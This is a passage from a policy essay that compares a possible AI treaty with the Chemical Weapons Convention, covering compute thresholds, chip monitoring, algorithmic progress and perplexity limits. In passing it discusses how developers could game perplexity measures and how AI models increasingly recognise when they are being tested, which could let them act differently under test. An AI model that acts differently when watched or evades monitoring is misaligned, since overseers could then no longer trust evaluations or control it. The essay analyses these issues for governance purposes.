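Supporters of a ban can reply that an AI treaty could borrow only part of Article II, which defines toxic chemicals by their effect on living things but exempts permitted purposes. The treaty could define prohibited AI by its effects and leave out the exemption. MIRI's drafts do roughly this by banning any AI that could destroy humanity. The Convention itself comes close to this for Schedule 1 chemicals, because its limit of one tonne per country applies even to laboratories with good reasons for wanting more.

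A treaty can be drafted this way, but it loses the exception that keeps the Convention's very broad definition from outlawing ordinary industry. Its own definition must therefore be so narrow that it covers almost nothing people want to keep. "Able to destroy humanity" may be narrow enough, but it is very hard to test. Laboratories can measure a poison's toxicity with a tiny dose, but nobody can make a small, safe sample of superintelligence. The drafters therefore have to rely on a proxy such as training compute, which will cover some harmless projects.

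The Future of Life Institute's statement suggests another kind of exception, which depends on scientific agreement and public support. A developer would then need evidence of safety, not just good intentions.

### Quantities, precursors and chips

Inspectors could check whether a developer's computing power fits its stated purpose, just as they can check whether a stock of chemicals does. For example, a hospital that rents enough computing power to train a leading model should have to explain why it needs that much to schedule its nurses. Ansari rates checks on cloud customers' identity and stated purpose as achievable in the near term, but notes that a customer could split a job among several providers.

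The comparison is least useful for the companies that matter most, the developers of general-purpose models. More compute makes these models better at many tasks, so a developer can always give a plausible reason for using more. The Convention's requirement that quantities of a toxic chemical be consistent with permitted purposes is weak for chlorine for the same reason, because industry uses so much of it.

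The analogy between chips and precursors has a deeper problem because training a model does not use up the chips. A chemical reaction does use up a precursor, so inspectors can compare what a plant bought with what it made and what is left. A chip can train a permitted model one month and a forbidden one the next, and it looks the same afterwards. A register of chips therefore shows a country's capacity to train models, but not whether it has trained a forbidden one.

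Inspectors would have to monitor the chips over time. A precedent is the START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which let each side keep inspectors at certain facilities around the clock. According to Wasil and colleagues, the later New START treaty relied instead on periodic inspections and data exchanges, perhaps because continuous monitoring was expensive.

Chips could also monitor themselves. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, and Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to meter compute. But the chip's owner can reach these counters through its firmware, so they would be the weakest option against somebody determined to cheat. Regulators currently rely on figures that developers report, and Ansari found no independent technical check on them in the European Union, the United States or Britain.

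The Convention's catch-all rule for plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals is easier to copy. The AI counterpart would be a duty to declare every large data centre, whatever its stated purpose. These centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance.

Identifying what a data centre is being used for is harder. AI training cannot be told apart from a climate simulation by electricity use alone. Software that also measures network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. OPCW inspectors have a similar problem recognising chemical weapons that are not on the schedules at plants in the catch-all category.

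### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

Making a given amount of sarin takes as much precursor today as it did in 1993, but the compute needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling because developers find better algorithms and training data.

Suppose the need falls threefold a year. This rate is an assumption, and MIRI's researchers use the same one. The amendment that added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 took 20 months from the first proposal to taking effect. Over the same period:

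1. Twenty months is 20 ÷ 12, or about 1.67 years.
2. The need falls by a factor of 3^1.67, which is about 6.2.
3. A model that needed 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations at the start would need only 10²⁴ at the end, and would no longer exceed a limit of 10²⁴.

The effect on small clusters is just as important. Under MIRI's draft rules, 16 H100 chips could stay outside the monitoring system. They would need about 720 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, but after 20 months they could train an equally capable model in about 115 days.

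Published estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that nearly agree. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency rose about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold a year.

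Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year.

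| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Fall over 20 months | Days on 16 H100s for what first took 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9-fold | 2.9-fold | 250 |
| Epoch AI | 2.8-fold | 5.7-fold | 130 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (same as the assumption) | 3-fold | 6.2-fold | 115 |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 10-fold | 70 |

None of these estimates accounts for what happened in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed figures OpenAI had published on its models' loss, a measure of their error in predicting text. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

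Those slopes do not translate directly into a rate for the table, because loss falls when a company uses more compute as well as when algorithms improve. If each equal step down in loss required the same multiple of compute, and all of the change came from algorithms, a threefold yearly gain would become 3^7.1, or about 2,400-fold. That is far too high to be a sensible estimate, and it shows how much the conversion depends on its assumptions. As a more modest illustration, if the yearly gain rose to tenfold, the compute needed would fall about 46-fold in 20 months, and the 16 chips would take 16 days.

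In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the change. gw suggests that OpenAI applied two years of ordinary research at once and then caught up on scale after failing for a time to expand pretraining. If so, threefold a year may still be a fair long-run average. But a sudden jump is a problem for a treaty even then, because the limit could be far too high for months before members lower it.

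Regulators have already run into the problem. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable ones. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, which makes the recommendation easier to trust.

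backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since clusters too small to attract attention might soon be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had described only most of its models, so the largest may well have used more. The news also does less damage to MIRI's drafts than to current laws, because their limit of 10²⁴ is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶.

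### Keeping the limit up to date

If nobody objected, the Convention's simplified procedure could add a chemical in about a year. Even that would be slow for a compute limit, which would be three times too high by then. The European Union's AI Act can be updated faster. As Al Ramiah and colleagues point out, the European Commission can change the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations without the full approval of the European Parliament.

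But a fast procedure does not help members agree on whether to raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, which Anthropic now considers too high. Developers keep using more compute for their largest models, so an old threshold covers more of them, while better algorithms allow dangerous models to be trained with less compute than the threshold.

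A treaty could lower its limit automatically and require a vote to stop the decrease. If the limit fell threefold a year, 10²⁴ operations would become about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. A single government could then no longer keep the limit out of date by delaying an amendment. But after a little over four years, the ban would extend down to 10²² operations, the level below which MIRI's draft requires no approval. Much ordinary research would then be illegal or need a permit. In Kaplow's terms, a rule loses its main advantage over a standard if lawmakers have to keep rewriting it.

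This is why MIRI also wants to restrict research on better algorithms. The restriction would slow the decay, but inspectors would have to look for research as well as machines, and a few researchers are much harder to find than a data centre.

### Disagreement over how to measure capability

Compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, so a treaty might instead limit some measure of the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

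Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model reads a passage it has not seen and gives a probability, *p*, to each word or piece of a word that actually comes next. For *n* pieces of text:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as somebody choosing between two equally likely options.

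Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. He included perplexity because, in his view, surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, whatever method a company uses.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarised them:

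- Perplexity misses progress from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but has a lower overall capability score, 137 against 149. A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.
- Developers could game it. They could change how they train a model so that its perplexity gets worse while its abilities stay the same, at almost no cost.
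- It would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI behaving in ways nobody intended.

OpenAI's own data confirm the first drawback. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have barely reflected the progress made in that time. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure does not capture advances outside pretraining, and proposed combining it with others.

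*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, illustrates how a developer could game a perplexity limit. It describes a hypothetical, very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives a probability of zero to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text is infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones might work. For example, changing what a model learns to predict could be an honest experiment or a way round the limit.

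Developers also split words into pieces differently, which changes the result. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic uses more pieces per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models look better on a simple comparison. OpenAI employees answered that this is not hard to correct for. They are probably right, since an auditor could measure prediction per character.

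The chemical negotiators had similar trouble with toxicity thresholds, but a government couldn't make nerve agent look harmless by preparing it for the test. A limit on perplexity would give companies a reason to train their models to look harmless when tested.

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the limit would slow development and members could improve it later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If somebody then stole the algorithms, or a company broke the limit, AI capabilities could increase suddenly.

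Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the real concerns, but not necessarily easier to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the AI research abilities of new models are becoming harder to measure. Tests of the same trend can also give conflicting results. One of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows no acceleration, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

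AI models may become harder to test if they can recognise when they are being tested. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) compared 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, with 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a situation looked fake. This does not show that they behaved differently as a result, but a model that recognises a test could do so. Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests in a similar way, with software that detected when a test was running.

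No current measure is good enough to be the sole basis for a treaty. Anthropic is right that perplexity is too easy to game to be the only limit, but its alternatives need outside testers with deep access to a company's models. OpenAI's proposal at least starts with a number that developers already record.

### Inspections and how breaches come to light

A challenge inspection would work differently at a data centre than at a chemical plant. Under the Convention, a state can have up to five days before it must let inspectors into an undeclared site. Chemicals can leave traces in soil and equipment, but an operator can stop a training run and delete the records in minutes. Thousands of chips and their power supply would be hard to move in five days, so inspectors would be more likely to find out how much computing power the site has than how it was recently used.

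Anthropic has already given outside evaluators extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

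This resembles the Convention's "managed access", which lets a state protect secrets unrelated to the accusation. An AI developer's secrets, however, are what an inspector needs to see. The assessment was also voluntary, so it does not show what a company would do if the findings could stop it from training its next model.

The world has learned about gaps in the chemical system mostly from attacks. The chlorine attacks in Syria, the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury and the 2020 poisoning of Navalny with an unlisted agent each exposed something inspectors had not been looking for. The harm was terrible but limited, and governments could investigate and change the rules afterwards.

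Regulators could learn from AI misuse in the same way. IT之家 reported that McCandlish said an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside regulation because of a compute threshold. Anthropic now wants a lower threshold. Regulators can correct a gap like this as long as they are still able to respond after each failure.

If MIRI is right, the first serious violation of a superintelligence ban could kill everyone, leaving nobody to amend the treaty. Enforcers would have to catch a violator before the harm occurred, which the OPCW's routine industry inspections are not publicly known to have done.

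Other treaties offer some hope, because outsiders have exposed secret programmes before anybody used the weapons. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then found violations, as Wasil and colleagues recount. A large AI project also needs many skilled people, some of whom might reveal it. But defectors exposed the huge Soviet biological weapons programme only after many years, and a similar delay might be too long for AI.

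### Military value and industry support

If chemical weapons are unreliable and often less useful than conventional ones, governments gave up little by banning them. Advanced AI could help with intelligence, planning, cyberattacks and weapons design, as well as the civilian economy. A state that secretly broke a ban on advanced AI could therefore gain much more than one that hid mustard gas, and other states would need stronger checks before they trusted the agreement.

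Rivals can agree to limit weapons of high military value, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals, but that military value makes verification fragile. Russia halted New START inspections in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. An AI treaty between rivals could also break down over a dispute unrelated to AI.

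Chemical companies could support a ban without losing much business because they had no wish to sell the weapons. A cap on AI would limit AI companies' most important product, though some have still asked for limits. A company may welcome a limit that also binds its rivals, particularly if the limit is temporary and set a little above its current models. Companies are much less likely to keep supporting a ban with no end date.

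States can also recognise a chemical attack more easily than a breach of an AI prohibition. Victims have symptoms, and laboratories can identify the chemical in blood or soil, even if the attacker denies using it. For AI misuse, investigators may be able to show what happened but not which model the attacker used or what its developer knew. A forbidden training run may leave no victim and no sample. The evidence would be records, electricity use, chip purchases and witnesses, most of which the accused would control.

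### The strongest cases for and against

Optimists can reply to critics that compute limits need not define a ban on AI, just as the schedules do not define the ban on chemical weapons. A laboratory that used a clever algorithm to build a forbidden system with little compute would still break the ban, so an outdated limit would make violations harder to detect without making them legal.

AI's inputs may also be easier to control than those of the chemical industry. The world makes too much chlorine for anyone to inspect it all. By contrast, a small number of companies make the most advanced AI chips, and the largest data centres are visible from the air. Governments that accepted a treaty covering thousands of chemical plants could plausibly accept one covering far fewer AI facilities.

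Sceptics reply that the open definition works in chemistry because everybody can eventually recognise a violation. Someone falls ill, laboratories find a poison, and governments can apply the purpose test to a real case. An open ban on superintelligence would depend on an ability that nobody can safely test, and its input limits may need changing every few months. States would have a right to condemn a violation but no reliable way to find one in time. Ansari adds that control over chips depends on their production staying concentrated, and that this concentration may not last long enough for engineers to build the monitoring hardware.

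The optimists have the better case on misuse, because courts and governments already judge purpose after the fact, and missing one violation need not prevent them from acting on later ones. The sceptics' objection is strong for superintelligence, because the danger depends on what somebody manages to build, and the optimists' best point addresses only what would be illegal. A treaty could meet this objection only with checks that stop a project before it is finished, and the Convention offers little experience with such checks.
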